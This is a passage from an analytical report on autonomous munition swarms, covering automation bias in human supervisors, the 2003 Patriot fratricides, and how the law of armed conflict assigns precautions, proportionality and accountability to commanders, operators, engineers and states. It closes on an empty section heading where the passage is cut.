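A supervisor with enough time and the right controls may still approve the wrong strike because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends even when other information contradicts it, and to overlook problems it hasn't flagged. This habit is easy to acquire because, if the recognition software is right in 19 cases out of 20, a supervisor who approves everything will be right just as often, and much faster than a colleague who checks.

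The bias compounds the shortage of time. Suppose one of the 20 strikes in a minute is aimed at a civilian vehicle. A supervisor who checks six at random has a 30% chance of checking that one. If the supervisor then overrules the software only half the time, the chance of stopping the strike falls to 15%. The one-half figure is invented, but any rate below 100% would put the chance of stopping the strike below 30%.

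People don't always defer. The commanders at the Swarm Forge trial rejected the white pickups, but those pickups were outside the permitted area, which gave the commanders a reason to refuse that didn't depend on the recognition software.

The Patriot crews of 2003 had less information. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies incoming objects and can engage them with little human input. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the operators believed they were the target. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot.

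The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. The battery had limited access to the wider air picture because some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Defense Science Board's 2005 review of Patriot's record described the system's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software.

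Automation bias was therefore only part of the cause. The operators in the Tornado case had six times as long to judge one object as the supervisor in the time budget, but little independent information with which to question the label. More time looking at the same wrong symbol would probably not have saved the aircraft. The comparison is limited because the operators thought that waiting might get them killed. Someone supervising an attack on parked trucks can usually let a munition circle, although that is less true if the trucks are about to open fire.

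### What the supervisor can see, contest and override

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, November 2026), a study of swarms in disaster response, makes a similar case about information. Longo argues that having a human in the loop isn't enough. Control depends on what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, whether operators can contest and override its conclusions, and how their organisation later judges what they did. The study is a selective literature review and reports no experiment of its own. It concentrates on civilian crises, although the research project behind it covers both military and rescue uses.

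Longo cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and suitable intentions. Without them, a requirement for human approval may encourage "rubber-stamping". The Patriot operators had the power to withhold fire but lacked much of the knowledge that would have given them a reason to do so.

The study's main example is remote triage, in which drones help decide which casualties need care first. In one set of tests it cites, heart rate estimates from a drone were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall and failed completely in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results. A screen that shows only a category and a single confidence score hides these differences, so the operator has little basis for refusing the decision they are asked to approve.

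A targeting screen could mislead in the same way. An operator who sees "Military truck, 93%" can't tell that the sun was low, that two munitions disagreed, or that the truck was last seen 40 seconds ago and its position on the map is a prediction. Longo suggests asking developers three questions that apply to munitions with little change: whether operators can tell a measured location from a predicted one, whether the display shows conflicts between sensors or merges them, and what the swarm does when it loses its link to the operator.

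The answers take time, however. If a fuller display lengthens each check from 10 seconds to 15, the supervisor can examine four strikes in the minute instead of six. Those four judgements may be better, but 16 strikes now go unexamined. A rescue coordinator can often query a triage category and change it later, but when a munition is seconds from impact, contesting a label is useful only if the munition waits for the answer. The civilian findings therefore apply better to the design of the screen than to the pace of the decision.

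Some developers hope to ease the pressure with adaptive autonomy, in which a system estimates the operator's workload and takes over tasks when that workload gets too high. The algorithm in the OFFSET study had done this in an earlier experiment, where it improved overall performance in supervising a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Longo warns that operators may not understand why the system has taken over, and that people who mostly watch may become less ready to intervene. In an attack, the system would take over when the supervisor had the most strikes to watch, so the software would gain freedom just as human checks became scarcer. Engineers could instead use the workload estimate to slow the attack, by having munitions circle, if they have enough fuel, until the supervisor catches up.

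## What must a commander be able to judge for the attack to be lawful?

In the time budget above, 14 of 20 strikes go ahead without anyone examining them. The law of armed conflict does not require a person to examine every strike, but it does require the people who launch an attack to judge certain things about it. Whether those 14 strikes are lawful therefore depends on what the commander could know at launch and on how much of the swarm's activity counts as one attack.

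The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States and Israel haven't ratified it, but they accept the core of these rules as customary law. According to SIPRI (2023), nobody disputes that autonomous weapons must comply with the law, but how some of its rules apply to them remains unclear or disputed.

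### Knowing the bounds without the pattern

The commander from the first section sends eight munitions against six military trucks on a stretch of road. The commander knows the bounds, but not which munition will strike which truck, or when.

Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do "everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods. They must not launch the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". None of these duties refers to which weapon goes to which target. If staff have verified all six trucks and the munitions are identical, it makes no legal difference whether munition 3 or munition 5 destroys truck 2.

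Allocation does matter when there are too few munitions. If an attacker can gain a similar advantage from several objectives, Article 57(3) requires choosing the one where an attack is expected to cause "the least danger to civilian lives" and civilian objects. Suppose four munitions are available for the six trucks, which are equally valuable, and two of the trucks are parked beside a market. The attacker should spare those two. But the allocation formula has no term for civilians, so a tie-break such as distance or serial number could send munitions to the trucks beside the market. Engineers could make danger to civilians the tie-break instead, but someone would still have to set a number before launch for how much more valuable one truck must be than another before their advantages are no longer "similar".

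The principle of distinction is harder to apply if the commander describes the targets instead of listing them. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives, and Article 51(4) prohibits attacks "not directed at a specific military objective". The treaty text can be read as applying the specificity requirement either to the order or to the moment when a munition selects a vehicle. If it applies to the order, an order to attack six verified trucks is specific, but an order to attack any military vehicle in an area may not be. If it applies to the moment of selection, the broader order can be lawful, provided that the recognition software is good enough.

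A target description also leaves much of the verification to software. Whether that is enough depends on what other checks were feasible. If a munition could have sent a picture to an operator and circled for ten seconds, an attacker who skipped that step can hardly claim to have done everything feasible. The claim is more plausible under heavy jamming, when the picture might not have reached the operator.

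### Proportionality when the timing is open

A commander can estimate civilian harm without knowing the engagement pattern. Suppose the six trucks take ten minutes to drive the stretch of road and spend one of those minutes in front of a row of houses. Staff expect a strike there to kill four civilians and a strike anywhere else to kill none. If the swarm hits every truck once, at a random moment, the expected number of civilian deaths is 6 × 0.1 × 4, or 2.4. The commander can weigh that figure against the value of destroying six trucks. The treaty sets no acceptable ratio between the two, but it refers to harm that "may be expected", so the commander has to forecast the harm but doesn't need to know the exact sequence of strikes in advance.

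The calculation holds only if the strikes fall at random moments. If the road narrows at the houses, the trucks will slow down there. A coordination rule that favours slow targets, because they are easier to hit, might then place half the strikes in front of the houses, raising the expected number of deaths from 2.4 to 12. The commander doesn't need to know which truck the swarm will hit at the houses, but someone on the staff has to know that the rule favours slow targets, or the estimate will be too low.

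The commander could avoid the problem with a simple bound that forbids strikes in front of the houses. The munitions would then wait for at most a minute, and the expected number of deaths would fall to zero. Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of methods, so a commander who could have set this bound and didn't would find the attack hard to defend, even if an expected 2.4 deaths were not excessive.

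### One attack or many?

These duties apply to each "attack", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition contains no test for where one attack ends and the next begins. This omission rarely mattered when a crew dropped a few bombs on one target, but it is very important when one launch leads to 20 strikes over an hour.

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, examines what counts as a single attack in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024). The institute's summary, *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, gives an example. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the same system fires six shots at four tanks guarding the main routes of a city. If each shot counts as an attack, the commander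 has launched 13. If each activation counts as one, the commander has launched two, or one if the system stayed on in between.

Kwik proposes treating strikes that are close together in time and space as one attack. Counting each shot as an attack would make autonomous weapons unlawful altogether if a commander must make the legal judgements for each attack, because these weapons are meant to fire without a fresh human decision. Kwik also rejects counting each activation as an attack, since a single judgement could then cover a very large amount of autonomous activity. Under Kwik's test, the noon shots are probably one attack, and the afternoon shots might be one attack or as many as four, depending on how far apart the city's main routes are. The Asser Institute acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to count attacks.

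The table applies the three approaches to a swarm.

| What counts as one attack | Proportionality | Duty to verify and to cancel | What the forecast must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike | Harm from one strike against the value of one target | Separately for each munition, up to impact | Seconds, around one target |
| Each launch | Total harm against total advantage | Verification before launch; cancellation throughout the flight | The whole flight and the whole permitted area |
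| Each group of strikes close in time and place | Harm and advantage within the group | New verification before each group | Minutes, around one cluster of targets |

Grouping strikes into one attack can change the result of the proportionality judgement. Suppose striking five of the trucks would harm no civilians, but striking the sixth, parked beside a house, would probably kill three. A commander might find three deaths excessive for one ordinary truck but acceptable for a whole column. Counting the launch as one attack would then permit a strike that would be unlawful on its own, because the three deaths are weighed against the military advantage of destroying all six trucks.

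Counting each strike separately can be just as misleading. If an enemy radio link runs through two masts and works as long as either one stands, destroying only the first achieves nothing. That strike alone could not justify any civilian harm, although destroying both masts would bring a military advantage. Britain and several other states declared on ratifying the protocol that they measure the advantage expected from the attack as a whole. This resolves the case of the masts, but it doesn't resolve the case of the sixth truck until someone has decided what counts as the whole attack.

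The treaty does limit grouping in one case. Under Article 51(5), a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a town or similar area as a single objective. The rule was written for attackers who shell an entire district to hit a few targets in it. A swarm that strikes each target precisely doesn't do that, but a commander who makes one judgement for targets scattered across a town similarly groups them when assessing the attack. This is an argument for Kwik's approach wherever civilians live between the targets.

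The delay between launch and strike is another reason not to count a whole launch as one attack. Suppose the permitted area has no civilian vehicles in it at launch, and one enters at random every 20 minutes on average. The chance that none has entered is 95% after one minute, 61% after ten and 14% after 40. With twice the traffic, the ten-minute figure falls to 37%. A forecast that is good enough for a group of strikes within a minute or two may be nearly worthless for a munition that has circled for 40 minutes. *Principle of precautions*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), summarises the general rule that the higher the risk to civilians, the more care the law requires. An old forecast may therefore be acceptable over open sea but not over a market town.

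When strikes are grouped by time and place, a swarm that finishes with one column and flies on to another village half an hour later begins a new attack. Article 57 requires the people who decide on that attack to verify the targets again, but no person decides on it unless the swarm has to stop and wait for an order. Bounds on area and time can prevent this if they end the swarm's permission at the edge of the group that the commander has judged. The published outline of Kwik's test doesn't give a figure in minutes or metres for that edge, so commanders would need national instructions to apply the test consistently.

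### Calling the attack off

Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target isn't military, or that the civilian harm is likely to be excessive. Once a truck is visibly in front of the houses, the expected harm from striking it is four deaths. A commander who knows this must weigh those four deaths, rather than the average of 2.4, against the advantage that remains.

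If one truck turns out to be civilian, what the commander has to cancel depends on whether each strike or the whole launch counts as an attack. If each strike is an attack, recalling one munition is enough. If the launch is one attack, a literal reading would require the commander to call off all eight munitions. It makes more sense to read the duty as covering only the unlawful part, but the commander can cancel that part alone only if the software can remove one target and continue the rest of the attack. As the previous section showed, recalling a single munition may not save the truck, because another can take over the target.

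The treaty doesn't specify to whom the problem must become apparent. A munition's camera may show children around a truck while the commander sees only a symbol on a map. IIHL (2021), a roundtable paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, describes precautions as a continuous duty that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. It places the duty on people with both the authority and the practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only above a given level of command, but the paper finds no basis for that limit in the treaty. On this view, a junior operator with an abort button also has the duty.

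Because the duty to cancel an attack depends on the practical ability to do so, a commander who launches munitions without a radio link would seem to have no such duty. That would reward commanders for choosing less controllable weapons. Article 57 partly closes this gap through its rule on the choice of means. If a munition with a working link was available and would have served as well, the commander can be criticized for sending one without it. If no link could have survived the jamming, the commander has to rely more on bounds, a shorter flight or software that breaks off the attack by itself. Even when software follows an abort rule, the treaty places the duty to choose suitable means on people.

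An attack with loitering munitions is easier to suspend than one with shells, which nobody can stop after firing. A munition that can circle for ten minutes can wait while someone looks at a doubtful target. Because the treaty requires commanders to do what is feasible, those using swarms may have to do more during an attack than artillery commanders did.

### The comparison with artillery

Commanders have never decided exactly where each shell falls. An artillery order names a target and a number of rounds, but wind, barrel wear and small differences in the charge affect where each round lands. Some shells miss by a hundred metres, and nobody concludes that the officer failed to decide on the attack. If the law accepts this for shells, it is hard to see why it should require someone who launches more accurate weapons to specify the complete engagement pattern. The Lieber Institute article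 similarly says that the rules bind the commander of a drone swarm exactly as they bind one who orders an artillery strike, and it calls the difficulty "practical rather than doctrinal".

The comparison is persuasive as far as it concerns detail. It is weaker on the choice of object, because shells scatter around a point that a person has chosen, whereas a swarm may choose a different object. Suppose a gun is aimed at vehicle A from the earlier example, half its shells land within 100 metres of the aim point, and the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in every direction. The chance that a shell lands at least R metres away is then

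(1/2)^((R/100)²)

At 300 metres this is one in 512, and at 500 metres about one in 34 million, so if the civilian truck C is 500 metres from A, the gunners hardly need to consider it. The swarm in the example attacked C in half of all runs. That figure would be the same at 50 metres or five kilometres, as long as C was inside the permitted area and within reach, because the allocation formula did not depend on distance. A commander who thinks of a swarm as accurate artillery will look for civilians near A, when those at risk could be anywhere in the permitted area that the swarm can reach.

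Gunners also hit the wrong object when someone gives them the wrong coordinates. But a person identified the object before the gunners fired, and others could check that identification. In the swarm, the label on C and the decision to attack it can both come after launch.

The strength of this objection depends on the limits set on the swarm. If the swarm is given a list of six verified trucks, it can choose only among objects that a person has already approved, and the comparison with artillery mostly holds, although the timing of each strike, and therefore who will be nearby, remains open. If it is given a target description and a large area, it chooses the objects itself, and the scatter of artillery shells is no precedent for that.

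A better precedent might be an infantry commander who orders a company to clear a village and leaves the choice of targets to the soldiers. But those soldiers must follow the same rules as the commander when they decide on an attack. Software has no legal duties, so the judgements of the people who wrote, approved and launched it must cover whatever it chooses.

### What lets a user foresee the effects

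Kayser and Pletsch (2023) argue in *Increasing complexity* that a weapon's user must be able to predict an attack's effects on the target and its surroundings. They wrote the report for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. They compare newer weapons with Goalkeeper and Phalanx, automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Such a gun stays in one place, so the user knows roughly where it will fire. The user is close by, can see when the context changes and can switch the gun off. The gun also responds to a simple trigger, a projectile in the sky. A munition swarm can lack all of these advantages.

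Kayser and Pletsch therefore want users to understand what might trigger the weapon, to know which civilians, enemy units and objects are present, and to be able to limit the area, duration and types of target. They don't demand engineering knowledge, and point out that a driver can know what the pedals do without understanding a combustion engine. These are proposed rules, not settled law, but they fit Article 57 well because nobody can judge the expected harm of an attack without some idea of where it will happen, who is there and what triggers the weapon.

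The trigger may not be what the user believes it is. Kayser and Pletsch cite an algorithm that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs contained it. Recognition software trained on tanks in the desert could make a similar mistake, and its users would be confident about a trigger they had misunderstood.

For a swarm, the trigger also includes the coordination rule. Munition 3 attacked C because the software had mislabelled the truck and A had already been destroyed. A user who knows only how the recognition works can tell that C is at risk, but not how great the risk is. A cautious staff could assume that the swarm may attack any object in the area that the software might mistake for a target. Suppose the area holds 400 civilian vehicles and the software misidentifies one in fifty, as in the earlier example. It will treat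 about eight civilian vehicles as targets, more than the six real trucks. If the commander restricts the swarm to a stretch of road with ten civilian vehicles, the expected number falls to 0.2. The commander can see from these figures that the larger area is a bad idea, without knowing the engagement pattern.

Proportionality doesn't easily excuse such errors either. That rule applies to incidental harm, such as deaths in a house beside a military truck. A civilian vehicle that the swarm attacks by mistake is the target of the strike, and destroying it brings no military advantage. A commander who knows the error rate therefore has to reduce it as far as feasible, and can't simply count eight cars as incidental harm. The treaty gives no number for deciding whether the remaining error rate makes a weapon unlawful in a given place.

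Kayser and Pletsch add that a user whose swarm attacks several targets has to make several legal judgements, possibly within a short time. This agrees with the time budget in the previous section. Their point alone doesn't mean the user must make the judgements one at a time during the attack, since staff with a list can make all six before launch.

### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

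States have an earlier chance to catch these problems. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty falls on the state, not the commander. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish its findings.

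A review of a loitering munition would naturally cover its warhead, its accuracy and how often its recognition software errs, all of which can be measured on one munition. The coordination rule can't be measured this way because it has no effect until there are at least two munitions. Reviewers who tested munition 3 alone would learn that it sometimes misidentifies trucks, but not that it goes to C once A is destroyed. They also wouldn't learn whether the munitions' errors are independent or shared, so they couldn't tell how often a whole swarm would err at once.

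Emergent behaviour widens the gap, because even a line-by-line inspection of one munition's software may not reveal that behaviour. Kayser and Pletsch also warn of error cascades, in which one malfunctioning drone affects the others.

Article 36 is worded broadly enough to cover the group. An automatic way of dividing and timing strikes looks very much like a "method of warfare", even if a state argues that the coordination rule is only software and not a weapon. The term "autonomous weapon" raises a similar difficulty, because, as Pollard's *Regulating armed drone swarms under international law* points out, it refers to an ability and not to a particular form of weapon. A state that organises its reviews by type of hardware could buy an approved munition, add an approved radio, install a coordination application and never review the combination.

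Because the article covers use in "some or all circumstances", reviewers can also approve a swarm with conditions. They might permit it only in groups of up to ten, on tested plays, outside towns and with a link that lets an operator remove a target. Commanders would then have limits based on group tests and less to work out for themselves before a launch.

Article 36 is harder to apply to updates, because it covers a "new" weapon or method but doesn't say how large a change must be to count as new. In the earlier example, engineers made the civilian truck a planned target by raising the estimated hit probability from 0.5 to 0.7, without changing the munition, the order or the recognition software. A review limited to new hardware would miss that change, but a state that reviews every altered number will struggle to keep its software current during a war.

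## Who answers when a swarm strikes the wrong target?

Suppose that in the earlier example with three munitions, munition 1 destroys vehicle A, the software sends munition 3 to truck C, and the strike kills the truck's civilian driver. A commander ordered the launch against military vehicles in the area, and a superior approved the operation. An operator was watching on a screen and could have aborted the strike. The engineers knew from tests that their recognition software mistakes one civilian truck in fifty for a military one, and a ministry official approved the munition for service. Both states in this war have joined Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court.

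In 2019, states at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, so investigators must look for a person or a state. The SIPRI study *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) gives four reasons why this is hard. States disagree about what the law requires when a weapon selects its own targets. Unpredictable software revives old disputes about whether taking a risk with civilian lives is a crime. Many people, from programmers to commanders, share the work. Finally, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what the software did, although digital logs could help.

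### The state

A state that brings a claim over the driver's death must prove that the attacking side breached an international obligation and that the people responsible acted for their state. The second point is easy here because armed forces are an organ of the state, which answers for them even when they exceed their orders. The claimant doesn't need to know which munition hit the truck or which officer made the mistake.

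Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) argues that it is difficult to attribute a system's unpredictable actions to a state when no person specifically directed them. The difficulty seems exaggerated for a swarm that soldiers launched, because the launch is itself an act by the armed forces.

The breach is harder to prove. Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians the object of attack, and some lawyers think this covers only deliberate attacks. On that reading, an honest mistake about truck C doesn't break the rule, although indifference to whether the truck was civilian could violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The proportionality rule concerns the harm the attacker expected, so unexpected harm doesn't breach it either. The claimant's best argument may be that the attacker neglected feasible precautions.

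The attacking state would probably call the strike an accident. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2021 that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such" (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict). Switzerland argued in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by a malfunction. The two positions are closer than they appear, because the Swiss wording refers to "unlawful acts" and leaves open when harm from a malfunction is unlawful.

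The coordination rule weakens the accident defence here, because nothing malfunctioned when munition 3 turned towards C. Once the recognition software had mislabelled the truck, the allocation software would send a munition there in half of all runs, as its designers had written it to do. If the state never tested the munitions as a group, the claimant could also argue that the state failed in its duty to review the weapon. That failure is a breach in its own right, but Bo and colleagues point out that states seldom bring claims over such a breach unless it has contributed to a more serious violation.

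A state that loses the case must make full reparation, and may have to give assurances that it won't repeat the breach. But this is a claim between states, so the driver's family can't bring it. Mako warns that if they sue in a national court, state immunity may block the suit, and the software's design and training data may be classified.

### The commander who ordered the launch

A criminal court needs proof of a particular person's conduct and state of mind. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who aren't taking a direct part in hostilities, or against civilian objects. Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker acted "wilfully" and, unlike the Rome Statute, that the attack killed or injured civilians. The table, based on the study by Bo and colleagues, shows how the commander's state of mind affects the result.

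| The commander's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the swarm to attack civilians | Crime | Crime |
| Was practically certain that it would | Crime | Crime |
| Knew of a serious risk and launched anyway | Crime, according to the Red Cross commentary and international tribunals; some lawyers disagree | Probably no crime, according to many scholars; disputed |
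| Didn't know of the risk, but should have | No crime | No crime |
| Could not have known | No crime | No crime |

Neither treaty makes neglecting precautions a war crime on its own, but a prosecutor can use the neglect as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians. National law can be stricter. Some states criminalize certain war crimes even when they are committed through negligence, and others punish negligence through military discipline.

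The size of the permitted area can move a commander from one row to another. If a commander sends 20 munitions into the area from the previous section, with its six military trucks and 400 civilian vehicles, the software will mislabel about eight of the civilian vehicles. If its errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels at least one is 99.97%. With 20 munitions for about 14 apparent targets, the swarm will very probably attack a mislabelled civilian vehicle. A commander who knew this could hardly deny being practically certain that civilians would come under attack, even without knowing which ones. On the stretch of road with ten civilian vehicles, the chance of any mislabelling is 18%, and whether taking that risk is a crime depends on the treaty.

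A prosecutor charging a commander with a knowingly reckless launch relies on the commander's own act and doesn't need to treat the munition as a wrongdoer. The evidence would come from before the launch: the test report with the one-in-fifty figure, the traffic estimate, and any staff warnings. If the legal review had approved the swarm only for use outside towns and the commander used it inside one, that would help prove intent or knowledge.

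The commander's best defence would be that they misunderstood the coordination rule. A commander might know the recognition error rate and still believe, because the staff said so, that a spare munition would always join the attack on A or B. Bo and colleagues note that users of a weapon may assume that those who built and tested it acted in good faith. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the commander knew how reallocation worked, or at least knew that it could send a munition to any object the software had labelled as military.

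### Superiors and Article 28

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under that superior's control. It looks attractive for autonomous weapons because it doesn't require proof that the superior intended the crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime
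- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

The first condition fails if the only "subordinate" is munition 3. It destroyed a civilian truck, but a war crime also requires intent or knowledge, and the munition has neither. The last condition makes little sense for a machine, since no prosecutor can charge it. A commander can withdraw the munitions from service after the strike, but this is a maintenance decision and doesn't punish them.

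Some scholars nevertheless compare the relationship between commander and weapon to the one between commander and soldier. Under one proposal, a commander has effective control if he or she monitors the weapon in real time and can change its instructions or abort the mission. This test would be hard to meet for a swarm, because one person can check only a few strikes a minute. Oddly, a commander who launched without a radio link might also escape liability, because he or she would have less control.

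Mako's article contradicts itself on command responsibility. Mako first writes that the doctrine "fails when applied to AWS" (autonomous weapon systems) because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later recommends it for commanders who should have known that a system was likely to commit violations. States could adopt such a rule, but this would create a new form of liability, because Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate.

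Article 28 fits the superior who approved the operation better, because that superior has a human subordinate, the commander who ordered the launch. If the commander knowingly sent the swarm against civilians, and the superior should have known and did nothing, the superior can be liable. But if the commander was merely careless, there was no war crime for the superior to prevent. The lower "should have known" standard applies only to the superior's knowledge of the crime, and the prosecutor must still prove that the commander acted knowingly.

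The swarm also makes it harder for the superior to recognise a criminal order. An order to attack military vehicles in an area may be lawful on an empty road and unlawful beside a town, and its wording doesn't show which objects the software will choose. Reports of earlier mistakes could change what the superior should have known. If three previous launches had hit civilian trucks of the same model, a superior who let a commander keep launching the swarm would find it hard to claim ignorance.

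### The operator

The operator did not stop the attack, so the case depends on whether failing to act can be a crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from failing to act when under a duty to do so. However, the states that negotiated the Rome Statute couldn't agree on a general rule about omissions, and lawyers still dispute whether one exists in customary law. Bo and colleagues therefore leave open whether failing to stop an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon counts as committing a war crime.

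Even where it does, the prosecutor must prove that the operator knew C was civilian and had time to act. In a swarm, an abort order might not have saved the driver, because munition 2 might have taken over the target. The prosecutor would therefore also need to show that the operator could remove the target itself, and that the change would have reached the whole swarm in time.

Operators may still attract more blame than their control justifies. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites studies of aviation accidents in which automation had taken over much of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. It also quotes a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets. A source in that report described staff as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the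 target was male. Swarm operators could end up in the same position if they approve strikes faster than anyone can examine them. The log would name an operator for every strike, even though that person might have made no real decision about any of them.

### Developers and approving officials

The engineers may have had more influence on the strike than the operator did. In the earlier example, raising the estimated hit probability from 0.5 to 0.7 was enough to make C a planned target. But this influence doesn't by itself make them guilty of a crime. The most suitable rule, Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, covers anyone who aids or abets a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Engineers who wanted to improve the weapon's accuracy had no such purpose, even if they knew about the figure of one in fifty. Other international criminal law may require only knowledge that one's work will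 assist a crime, but such knowledge is also hard to prove against a programmer who has never heard of this launch.

A case against the engineers for assisting a crime usually fails if the commander lacked criminal intent, because there is then no crime to assist. The engineers' contribution must also have had a substantial effect, and their work must be sufficiently connected to the war. That connection is difficult to show if they finished years before the war began. Engineers who change the software during the war are more exposed to prosecution. Responsibility is also harder to establish because one team may have written the recognition software and another the allocation software that coordinates the munitions. Each could correctly say that its own component would have harmed nobody without the other.

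The official who approved the munition would face the same criminal test as the engineers. If the official approved it carelessly, for instance without asking how the munitions would behave as a group, the state is more likely to be held responsible than the official is to go to prison.

Armed forces can also act without a criminal trial. After an administrative investigation, they can discipline an officer for ignoring the weapon's manual, or conclude that the training was inadequate. In principle, such investigations suit a swarm better than a trial does, because they can examine the entire system. But critics say that armed forces often treat each incident separately and miss recurring causes. If investigators never compare C's destruction with earlier strikes, they may blame bad luck for a repeated software error.

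### Is there a responsibility gap?

So the driver may be dead and every person involved may have a defence. Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally answer for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. Matthias argued that a machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its user can predict its behaviour well enough to be blamed fairly. In his view, society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

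Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates. Programmers can't foresee every choice an autonomous weapon makes, and if they warned the army about the weapon's limitations, responsibility passes to those who used it anyway. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

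The argument depends on how unpredictable the weapon is. An analyst who knew about C and its false label could have calculated the chance of the strike by hand, so any gap here comes from people not doing the calculation. The argument is stronger for a policy that engineers trained in simulation, because it may behave in ways that nobody can work out beforehand. It is strongest for weapons that keep learning during a war, the kind Matthias had in mind, but some states have said they would never deploy those.

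A swarm with readable rules is more likely to raise the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none seems responsible. The engineers know the software's error rate, the intelligence staff know the traffic, the commander knows the size of the permitted area, and the planner knows that the swarm can reassign munitions. Together they know enough to foresee the strike on C, but nobody has combined the information. Longo similarly finds that responsibility gaps arise "at the joints between levels" of a system, where one group's work passes to another.

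People can shift blame for a strike even when no autonomous weapons are involved. Bo quotes the lawyer Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on ordinary air strikes, where the specialist who estimated the casualties can blame pressure from the commander, and the commander can blame the estimate. A swarm adds engineers, data labellers and testers to the people among whom blame can be shifted. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed also finds accountability problems throughout a weapon's life cycle and calls for a mechanism to assign accountability.

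One strong reply to Sparrow is that whoever launches the weapon accepts the risk. A person who releases a dangerous dog in a playground can't escape blame by saying that the dog chose whom to bite. Devitt (2023), in the chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, applies a version of this argument to autonomous weapons. Commanders could set out in an "advance control directive" what a weapon may do when events move too fast or too slowly for human attention, just as patients can decide in advance which treatment they want if they become unable to speak. Commanders would first study the weapon in simulations and trials, at a speed that lets them follow its decisions. Whoever authorised the directive would then be accountable for what the weapon did under it.

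This reply works well for outcomes the commander examined. If a simulation had shown munition 3 attacking a mislabelled truck and the commander signed anyway, it is fair to blame the commander for C. The reply is less convincing if the swarm did something that never appeared in the trials. Devitt concedes that a directive may not explain emergent behaviour, and Devitt's account of moral responsibility requires that a person could reasonably have foreseen the result. Signing doesn't make a result foreseeable, though a commander who signs without knowing what the swarm might do is still to blame for taking that chance. Even then, a criminal conviction would require the state of mind specified in the statute.

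Another reply is that the state remains liable even if no individual is guilty. This is a good answer to who should pay, but only a partial answer to Sparrow, who wanted a person to be responsible for the death. The reply also depends on another state being willing to bring a claim.

Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, objects that human soldiers leave the same gap. A soldier who attacks a civilian truck in the honest belief that it is a tank commits no war crime, so autonomous weapons would be worse only if they caused more such cases. Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. Bo adds that armies lack the statistics on human targeting errors needed for a fair comparison. By May 2025, when Bo's reply appeared, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so courts have not tested either view.

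Heller is right that a death without a conviction doesn't prove that swarms are special. But unlike a soldier's mistake, a software mistake can recur in every copy under the same conditions until someone corrects it. After the first strike on a truck like C, the army can find out why it happened. A commander who has read the findings and sends the same software into the same traffic can no longer plead honest ignorance. The accountability gap is therefore widest for the first error of its kind, and later it depends on whether the army investigates and tells its commanders what it found.

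### How the swarm combines its readings

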